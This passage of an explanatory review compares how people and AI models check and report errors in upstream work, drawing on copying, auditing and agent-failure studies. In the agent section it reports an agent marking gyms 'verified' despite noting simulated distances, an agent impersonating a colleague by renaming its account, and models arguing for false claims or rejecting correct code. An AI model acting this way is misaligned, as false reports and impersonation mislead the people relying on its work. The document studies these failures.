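People bought more often as their doubts grew, but doubt does not explain the jump at the ninth and last position. The estimates hardly changed between the eighth and ninth positions, yet purchases doubled in the groups paid for the chain's result. Responsibility is a natural explanation, because the ninth person's copy decided everyone's pay and nobody could correct it afterwards. However, purchases also rose by half in the other groups, where the last position made no difference to pay. The ninth position was also always the last task of a round, which may have affected how people behaved.

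People couldn't tell which messages were wrong, so they were deciding how much to check in general. At the ninth position in the groups paid for the chain's result, they bought the original for 17 of 41 wrong messages (41%) and 82 of 211 right ones (39%).

At the low price, they probably checked too little. Suppose a participant whose pay depends on her own copy puts the chance that the message is right at *p*, and she copies correctly 95% of the time. Seeing the original then increases her expected winnings by

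(1 − *p*) × 0.95 × 50 yuan.

If *p* is 0.9, this comes to 4.75 yuan, which is more than the low price of 3. Buying is worthwhile at 3 yuan when *p* is below 94%, and at 15 yuan when it is below 68%. In these groups the average estimate was already below 94% at the third position, but people bought the original in only about a fifth of all tasks at the low price. Breitmoser and colleagues calculate that participants lost 8.6% of their average earnings by not buying when the message was wrong, and 2.4% by buying needlessly. These figures rely on hindsight, because participants had to decide without knowing which messages were wrong.

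### Doubting the input and working carefully anyway

The participants did not put less effort into their own step when they doubted their input. Their average estimates fell from about 99% at the first position to between 74% and 80% at the ninth, but they copied the message on the screen about as accurately at the end as at the beginning. In theory, doubt should reduce effort, because carefully copying a message that is already wrong achieves nothing.

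Breitmoser and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to people's effort and found that the stated estimates received almost no weight. They call this "belief negligence". One of their regressions does show a small link, with copying about one point less accurate when the estimate is 25 points lower. The test may also have missed differences in effort, because most people copied correctly about 95% of the time and trying harder could not have improved their results much.

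The estimates were sometimes far off. In the groups that could not buy the original and were paid for the chain's result, people at the ninth position put the chance that the message was right at 80%, when it was 63%. Where people could buy the original, their estimates of 75% and 78% were too low, as 84% and 88% of the messages were right. They apparently did not allow for the checks that earlier workers had paid for.

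People in the chain could not find out about those checks. Someone who bought the original and found an error could fix it but could not add a note. The next person saw only another string of 12 characters and might pay to check it against the original again. Flagging an error can therefore save work even when silently fixing it would have produced the same answer.

### Errors that give the expected answer

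Workers who have the source may still need a reason to consult it, such as a surprising result. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, using a data exercise that 1,036 candidates started during the World Bank's recruitment of research assistants and fellows.

The candidates analysed an invented trial of a teaching method in two states. They first read the results of real trials of similar methods, which were all positive, and most candidates predicted a similar effect. In the data, 99 stood for a missing test score, as the accompanying list of definitions explained. Anyone who overlooked this treated 99 as a real score.

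Ferman and Finamor had built the data so that this mistake made the method look clearly beneficial in one state and clearly harmful in the other. With the missing scores removed, the method had practically no effect in either state. Candidates were randomly assigned to start with either the state with the expected result or the one with the surprising result.

The main analysis covers 788 candidates who had shown they could run this kind of calculation. When the mistake gave the expected result, 7.8% noticed it at the first opportunity. When it gave the surprising result, 8.8% did, a difference too small to rule out chance. In an unplanned comparison, the researchers also looked at how many candidates noticed the problem only in the second state. Together, the two comparisons suggest that surprise raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant effect.

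The paper calls this an increase of almost 20%, which is correct relative to 7.8%. But whichever result they saw, over 90% of the candidates missed the mistake at first, even though they were applying for a job and had the definitions in front of them. Candidates with above-average scores on the earlier questions noticed it more often, but there was no sign that they relied less on a surprising result to do so.

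The negative result was only mildly surprising. A teaching method can do harm, so a candidate might have taken the result as a genuine finding. A figure of 35 seats is harder to accept as genuine. The models that Yee and colleagues tested also recovered more often from large errors than from small ones.

Even if surprise makes workers only slightly more likely to check a result, the effect can matter when the same workers handle many results. Suppose this year's coaches have only 45 seats, but the colleague reads last year's list and reports 53. The organiser expects about fifty, so she has no reason to check. If workers question only the results that surprise them, the errors they miss will tend to agree with what everyone already thought. Ferman and Finamor warn that coding mistakes could bias published research in this way, even if every researcher is honest.

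### Answers that are already filled in

Workers often find an intermediate answer already filled in where they would otherwise write their own. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, studied this with 111 junior auditors. Each auditor read about a client and rated 19 risks, 14 of which had risen or fallen since the previous year. Some received a form already filled in with last year's ratings and supporting evidence, while others received a blank form and last year's ratings in a separate file.

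Both groups had the same information, but auditors with the filled-in form recognised fewer of the changes. They did better on the five risks that had not changed, where keeping the old rating was correct.

Some auditors also read a short statement from the firm that asked them to focus on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and explained how this would help the audit. Among these auditors, the filled-in form no longer had a significant disadvantage, and it kept its advantage on the unchanged risks. The evidence that the statement reduced the harm is only suggestive, because the effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold even on a one-sided test.

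General reminders to be sceptical had not helped in an earlier experiment with the same exercise. The new statement was more specific about what to check but, unlike the warnings that helped Gong's models most, it did not point to any error. It also made the task easier, because the auditors no longer had to worry about choosing the exact rating. Bonner and Majors think people leave existing entries alone partly because they assume the firm approves of the entries and partly to save effort. Their data gave some support to both explanations, but none to a third, that people expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by doing nothing.

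### Reporting a colleague's mistake

Someone who finds an error may not report it. Reviewers of audit papers seldom catch more than half of the errors planted in them, so auditors sometimes find an error after the review is over. Gold-Nöteberg and colleagues asked 190 German auditors, most of them in their first years at a large firm, what they would do in that situation.

In the story, the auditor is tidying up a file and discovers that the client has overstated its income by more than the file shows. Two levels of review have missed this, and the client's president wants as few corrections as possible. The researchers varied three details:

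- The office either blamed people for mistakes or treated mistakes as a chance to learn.
- The error was either a wrong sum or a missing step.
- Either the auditor or a colleague of the same rank had made it.

The auditors then rated how likely they were to report the problem, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

| Office | Who made the error | Wrong sum | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
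| Blames people | the auditor | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| Blames people | a colleague | 7.51 | 8.19 |
| Open about mistakes | the auditor | 9.39 | 7.90 |
| Open about mistakes | a colleague | 8.81 | 8.96 |

The average rating for a colleague's error was 7.86 in the blaming office and 8.89 in the open one. The type of office made no significant difference for the auditor's own error. Gold-Nöteberg and colleagues had expected people to be more reluctant to report others' errors than their own, because many regard it as telling tales. A downstream worker who objects to a subanswer is usually reporting someone else's mistake, so an organisation's climate may matter particularly when a task is divided.

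These ratings show what people say they would do. In the blaming version, reporting the error would make the auditor's annual evaluation much worse, yet auditors who had made the error themselves still gave an average of 8.85. Some may have been describing how a good auditor ought to behave. About a third of all participants chose 10, which left little room for differences between the versions.

Ratings had more room to rise in a pilot with 176 auditors from other firms, where the average was only 6.35. Again, people were more willing to report in the open office, by about 1.4 points. But in the main experiment the office mattered for wrong sums and not for missing steps, while in the pilot it mattered more for missing steps. The pilot used a somewhat different case, with a second error in every version, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely on either result about error type.

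### Evidence that failed agents did not use

AI agents work in steps, using tools such as a web browser and often exchanging messages with other agents. An agent's logs record what it had read before it went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, taken from two public collections. Most of the tasks were questions that required research.

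For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, then checked whether anything in the log contradicted it before the run ended. They found such evidence in 68 runs (72%). In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but none mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. These 60 runs are 88% of the 68. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs.

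In one of the 19 runs, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Similarly, reasoning models that supported false claims about health and science often voiced doubts before arguing for the claims.

The paper also describes a run from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Evidence of what had gone wrong appeared twice in the log, but the agent never reconsidered.

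An agent, tool or checking step flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The agent that had made the error or the one directing the team flagged it in 17 of these runs, a tool or checking step in 9, and another agent in only 3. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", but there was no follow-up.

In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses removed the error completely, though four removed part of it. The agents typically changed their next steps but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem, so they soon ran into it again.

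### What a sample of failures can show

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so the 88% does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence across all runs. Suppose 1,000 runs contain both an error and evidence against it, and agents use the evidence and succeed in 900 of them but ignore it and fail in 100. A study of the failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time, although they did so in only 10% of all the runs.

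The finding that no response removed the error has a similar problem. The researchers recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure, which excludes any error the agents had fully corrected. The agents did correct some errors. In 11 runs, the recorded error came after the step that people had previously marked as decisive, mostly because the agents had fixed the marked mistake and then failed because of a different one.

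Another limit is that a model, Anthropic's Claude, did the annotation. In the runs that had a human label for where the error started, Claude's label was within one step of it 59% of the time. Nobody has measured how well Claude agrees with people about the contrary evidence, which may also be much easier to see for a reader who has the whole log than for an agent in the middle of the task.

Some agents may have run out of time to use the evidence. In 16 of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Still, the study shows that many failures could have been prevented if someone on the team had acted on information already in the log.

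### What checking and reporting depend on

Both people and models need access to the source to check upstream work. The participants in Wuhan could find a wrong message only by buying the original. In about a fifth of the failed runs by another system, CaptainAgent, the error began when the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task. The team could then check its work against those instructions and still answer the wrong question.

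Access to upstream work is of little use if nothing prompts the worker to look at it. Surprise can prompt a check, but not when an error fits the worker's expectations, and it rarely did so even among candidates who wanted a job at the World Bank. Checking also depends on price and effort. Raising the price from 3 to 15 yuan cut purchases by more than 40%, and models reviewing software patches stopped more of the wrong ones when their settings allowed them to do more work.

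Responsibility can prompt workers to check upstream work even when nothing in it surprises them. The ninth person in a chain bought the original far more often than the eighth, although both had almost the same doubts about the message. A model may need to be told that checking is part of its task. A one-sentence request to check made models much more likely to report flawed premises in mathematics problems. A clear assignment seems to help both people and models, though nobody has shown that models feel responsible in the way that people may.

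A worker who finds an error also needs a way to report it to a person or program that can change the record. The copying task offered no way to report errors, the auditors in the blaming office had reason not to report them, and the agents who wrote "please verify" got no answer. If the organiser discovers that 35 seats should be 53, she can correct her own sum at once, but the colleague pricing three extra coaches will keep using the old figure until somebody tells him.

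## How much checking each worker should do

A worker who questions everything she receives will catch more wrong subanswers, but she will also reject right ones and repeat her colleagues' work. How much she should check depends on how reliable she is compared with her colleagues, what she can check against, and who deals with her objections.

### When a worker and a message disagree

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the pupils will fit in the coaches. Suppose the organiser is right with probability *a* when she works alone, a colleague's message is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, 100 questions divide up like this:

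| | Message right | Message wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser right alone | 72 | 8 |
| Organiser wrong alone | 18 | 2 |

She and the message disagree on 26 questions, and the message is right on 18 of them, or 69%. In general, the chance that the message is right when they disagree is

(1 − *a*)*b* / [(1 − *a*)*b* + *a*(1 − *b*)].

This is more than one half whenever *b* is greater than *a*, so if she has no other information, she should follow whichever is more reliable.

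If she follows every message, she is right 90 times instead of 80. As with the 1,000 trips earlier, her 10% override rate (8 of 80) does not indicate a fault.

If she reports every disagreement as an error in the message, 18 of her 26 reports (69%) are false alarms. She catches 8 of the 10 wrong messages and misses the other 2 because she makes the same mistake.

She does better if she can settle each disagreement by looking at the hire firm's list, which makes her right 98 times. But she needs 26 look-ups to correct 8 answers. If a look-up takes five minutes, she spends about 16 minutes on look-ups for each corrected answer, on top of the time she spends working out all 100 answers herself.

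### Shared mistakes and degrees of certainty

Errors are often not independent. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that workers who inherit the same source or premise can all reproduce the same error. Suppose the organiser and her colleague are as reliable as before, but are both wrong on 8 questions instead of 2. They then disagree only 14 times, and the message is right in 12 of those cases (86%). She now catches just 2 of the 10 wrong messages, and an even larger share of her reports are false alarms. A copy of the upstream model is likely to be in a similar position.

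The organiser is also more accurate on some questions than on others. Suppose she is right 99% of the time on 50 of the questions and 61% of the time on the other 50, for an average of 80%. If her errors and the message's are independent, she disagrees with the message about 5 times in the first group, and the message is wrong in over 90% of those cases. In the second group she disagrees about 21 times, and the message is wrong in only 15% of them. If she trusts herself in the first group and the message in the second, she gets 94 or 95 questions right without looking anything up. So it makes sense for her to reject 35 seats even if her colleague is usually more reliable than she is.

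To do this, a worker has to know which questions she is likely to get right. Hu's measurements, described earlier, suggest that open models predict this only moderately well for their own answers.

### When to discard a doubtful message

A worker can also set a suspicious message aside and answer from her own evidence. Suppose that discarding a wrong message raises her accuracy by *G* points on average, and discarding a right one lowers it by *L* points. Something marks certain messages as wrong, and a share *p* of the marked messages really are wrong. This share is the detector's precision. Discarding a marked message then changes her accuracy by an average of

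*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

When she disagrees with a message on a yes-or-no question, *G* and *L* are equal, so the break-even precision is 50%. In the first example, only 31% of the messages she disagreed with were wrong, so disagreement alone did not justify discarding them.

Gong and colleagues report break-even figures of about 66% for BIRD and 94% for 2WikiMultihopQA, and the formula gives the same figures from the gains and losses they measured. They report none for LBMusique, but their results imply one. Discarding all 160 messages there lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, while discarding the 70 wrong ones raised accuracy on those questions by 6.7 points. Discarding the other 90 must therefore have lowered accuracy on their questions by about 18.9 points, which puts the break-even at 74%.

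These figures come from the same data as the formula's inputs, so they don't test it. In a better test, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each message with the evidence and marked the ones it thought were wrong. Where a message was marked, GPT-4o-mini then answered the question without it. The table compares the formula's predicted change in overall accuracy with the measured change, in percentage points.

| Collection | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Break-even precision | Gemini's precision | Predicted change | Measured change |
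|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 92% | +3.4 | +6.0 |
| LBMusique | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% | 81% | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35% | −2.7 | −1.2 |

The formula predicted the right direction each time. The results were slightly better than predicted, perhaps because Gemini mostly marked messages that clearly contradicted the evidence, and GPT-4o-mini could use that evidence to answer. But the measured changes amount to about nine questions on BIRD and one or two on each of the other collections, so this is weak evidence for the formula.

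Gemini's precision was low on 2WikiMultihopQA largely because only 13% of the messages were wrong. When errors are rare, even a fairly careful checker marks many correct messages as wrong. Discarding every message is even worse, because precision then equals the share of messages that are wrong, which was below the break-even point in all three collections.

Asking the worker to check the marked messages worked less well than hiding them. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini gained only 0.7 points from chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to test a draft, answers them and revises the draft.

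### What the worker can fall back on

The break-even precision depends heavily on how well the worker does without the message. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave models a search tool that returned relevant material, misleading material or nothing. If we treat the tool's results as the message, *L* is the score with relevant material minus the score with nothing, and *G* is the score with nothing minus the score with misleading material. The last column shows the formula's result for the models' scores.

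| Task and model | Relevant material | Nothing | Misleading material | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Checking factual claims, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |

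On HotpotQA, GPT-4o would gain from discarding suspicious results even if only a quarter of them were misleading. Llama should rarely discard them, because it can answer few of the questions on its own. Telling every worker to be suspicious could therefore help some and harm others.

In these tests, every search returned misleading material. When only an early result was misleading and later searches worked, Qwen scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 22.3 when it had no search material. A worker who can ask again should therefore ask again before giving up on a source. Telling the models to be sceptical helped only modestly.

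### What extra vigilance does to good inputs

An instruction to check is most useful if it helps the worker tell right inputs from wrong ones, but often it mainly makes the worker object more. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested small models on real Reddit questions, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. When told to check the premises, a model contested 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones. If a quarter of the questions had false premises, as they naturally do, only about 30% of its objections would be justified, compared with 25% if it objected at random.

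A simple classifier trained on the models' activations detected false premises better than the models did when asked directly. When Wagner told the models to check only where the classifier flagged a likely false premise, the share of justified objections tripled.

Asking a model to reconsider can also make it less likely to follow its peers, whether they are right or wrong. Qu and colleagues added a step in which models reflected on their answers after seeing six peers agree. When the peers were wrong, this cut the share of right answers that the models abandoned from 63.9% to 41.2%. When the peers were right, it cut the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both fell by a little over a third, because reflection mostly made the models return to their first answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only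 to resist persuasion also became poor at accepting corrections, and models trained both to resist and to accept persuasion had the best overall results.

False alarms can be very common in code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether programs met a written description, without letting them run the programs. On a collection of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. This rose to 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 87.9% when it had to propose a fix as well. Asking for an explanation reduced the share of faulty programs it accepted from 3.7% to zero, so it rejected about ten more correct programs for each additional faulty one it caught.

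Somebody has to investigate each of these rejections, and may end up changing a program that worked. In nearly half of the false rejections, the five models claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. The task descriptions may be part of the cause, since when the models answered only yes or no, all five rejected more of the correct programs in this collection than in another. The effect of asking for an explanation also varied. On the same tasks, asking for one lowered the share of correct programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected, from 58.5% to 55.7%.

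Other tests found far fewer false alarms. In *RPCBench* (2026), which uses requests for recommendations, eleven models wrongly criticised fewer than 1% of the sound requests and caught about half of the flawed ones. An objection also does less harm if the worker still answers. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which combines text with images, models that caught more errors could also raise more false alarms, but each model refused outright to answer at most one of the 639 valid inputs.

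*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten AI agents that checked their own work on the command line. When a check indicated an error, the result was wrong about 93% of the time, but many wrong results also passed. About 10% of correct results failed. If a worker wrongly flagged correct messages at the same rate, she would raise 9 false alarms in 100 messages that included 10 wrong ones. Even if she caught all 10 errors, nearly half of her 19 reports would be mistaken.

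People also spend much of their checking effort on inputs that are already right. In the copying experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues, most of the last workers who bought the original already had a correct message. Buying it did not make their copies worse, because they could check the message against the original. But a worker who rejects a correct message without consulting a source may replace it with a wrong answer.

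### Three instructions compared

An organisation could tell workers to trust what they receive, to check and correct every input, or to follow their inputs and report any doubts separately. The table applies these instructions to the 100 questions in the first example. It assumes that workers check an input by working out their own answer, and that looking at the source always settles a disagreement.

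| Instruction | Right answers | Worker's own effort | Look-ups | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every message | 90 | none | none | Answers follow from the messages, and nobody has marked the errors |
| Check and correct every message | 98 | 100 answers | 26, by the worker | Answers follow from the messages only if the worker notes each correction |
| Follow, and report doubts separately | 90, or 98 once someone settles the doubts | 100 answers | 26, by whoever settles them | Answers follow from the messages, with the doubts beside them |

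Trusting every message is reasonable when errors are rare or do little harm, or when the worker knows much less than the colleague who sent the message. It is a poor choice if nobody else will check and the worker could easily spot errors.

Checking everything gives the most right answers before anyone else gets involved, but only if the worker can consult the source. Without the source, she gets 90 right if she follows the message whenever it disagrees with her own answer, and 80 if she follows her own answer. When several people receive the same figure and each checks it, they also repeat the same work. In Breitmoser's theory, the most efficient arrangement is to pay everyone for the chain's result and leave it to the last worker to buy the original. In the experiment, paying people for their own copies and selling the original cheaply worked better in most cases.

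When workers report suspected errors separately, a false alarm takes up someone's time but does not spoil a right answer. An overseer can also still use the record, which was the main argument for following subanswers. Workers without the source can do this too. But wrong answers stand until somebody deals with the reports, and if nobody reads them, the result is no better than trusting every message.

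The number of reports also has to be manageable. In the version where the organiser knew half of the questions well, she could report only her disagreements on those questions. She would then send about 5 reports instead of 26. Nearly all of the 5 would be justified, and she would still catch half of the wrong messages.

### Giving doubts a place of their own

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) is the closest test of separate reporting. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one detail. For example, a gauge might show that the end of a beam has moved down when the other figures imply that it moved up. Models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not mention flaws.

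Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together received 90 impossible problems and failed to reject 12. In 11 of those 12 cases, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as solved. In five of the 11, it mentioned the correction only in the text around its structured answer. A person reading the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that passed on only the structured answer would lose it.

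Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check. The table shows the results before and after this change for four Claude models. Sonnet 5's figures cover 16 pairs because its first run stopped early.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Valid problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
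| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 2 |

The gain for Opus 5 may be exaggerated, since it had rejected 23 to 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the original wording. The improvement for the two older models is too large to dismiss. They had often missed the flaw altogether in the earlier runs, so the new field may have led them to look for flaws as well as report them.

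With the new field, the models rejected only 4 of 106 valid problems, compared with Wagner's 57%. These problems contained everything needed to expose the flaw, whereas Wagner's small models had to rely on what they knew about the world. Inviting a worker to object therefore seems safer when the worker can test the objection. But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the field, and false alarms explain only part of this. Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer without rejecting any, so either the extra task interfered with the calculation or the drop was chance.

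The field was not an exact test of the third instruction, because a worker could report "flawed" only instead of "solved". Under that instruction, she would give the answer her input implies and report any doubts in a second field. She would not have to choose between objecting and answering, but the second field might reduce accuracy in the same way.

The wording of the request matters too. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents that check their planned actions. Having an agent try to prove an action wrong raised the share of tasks completed by 5.6 points if it first wrote down how the action might be wrong, but by only 0.1 points if it did not. An organiser could likewise write "these may be last year's coaches" and then check the date on the list, instead of noting that she doubts the figure.

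This method also made the agents consult more new information, 0.76 pieces per check on the tasks they completed, compared with 0.33 for an earlier method. Their most common error was still failing to make a necessary change, which is as hard to catch as the omission of the eight teachers from the passenger list.
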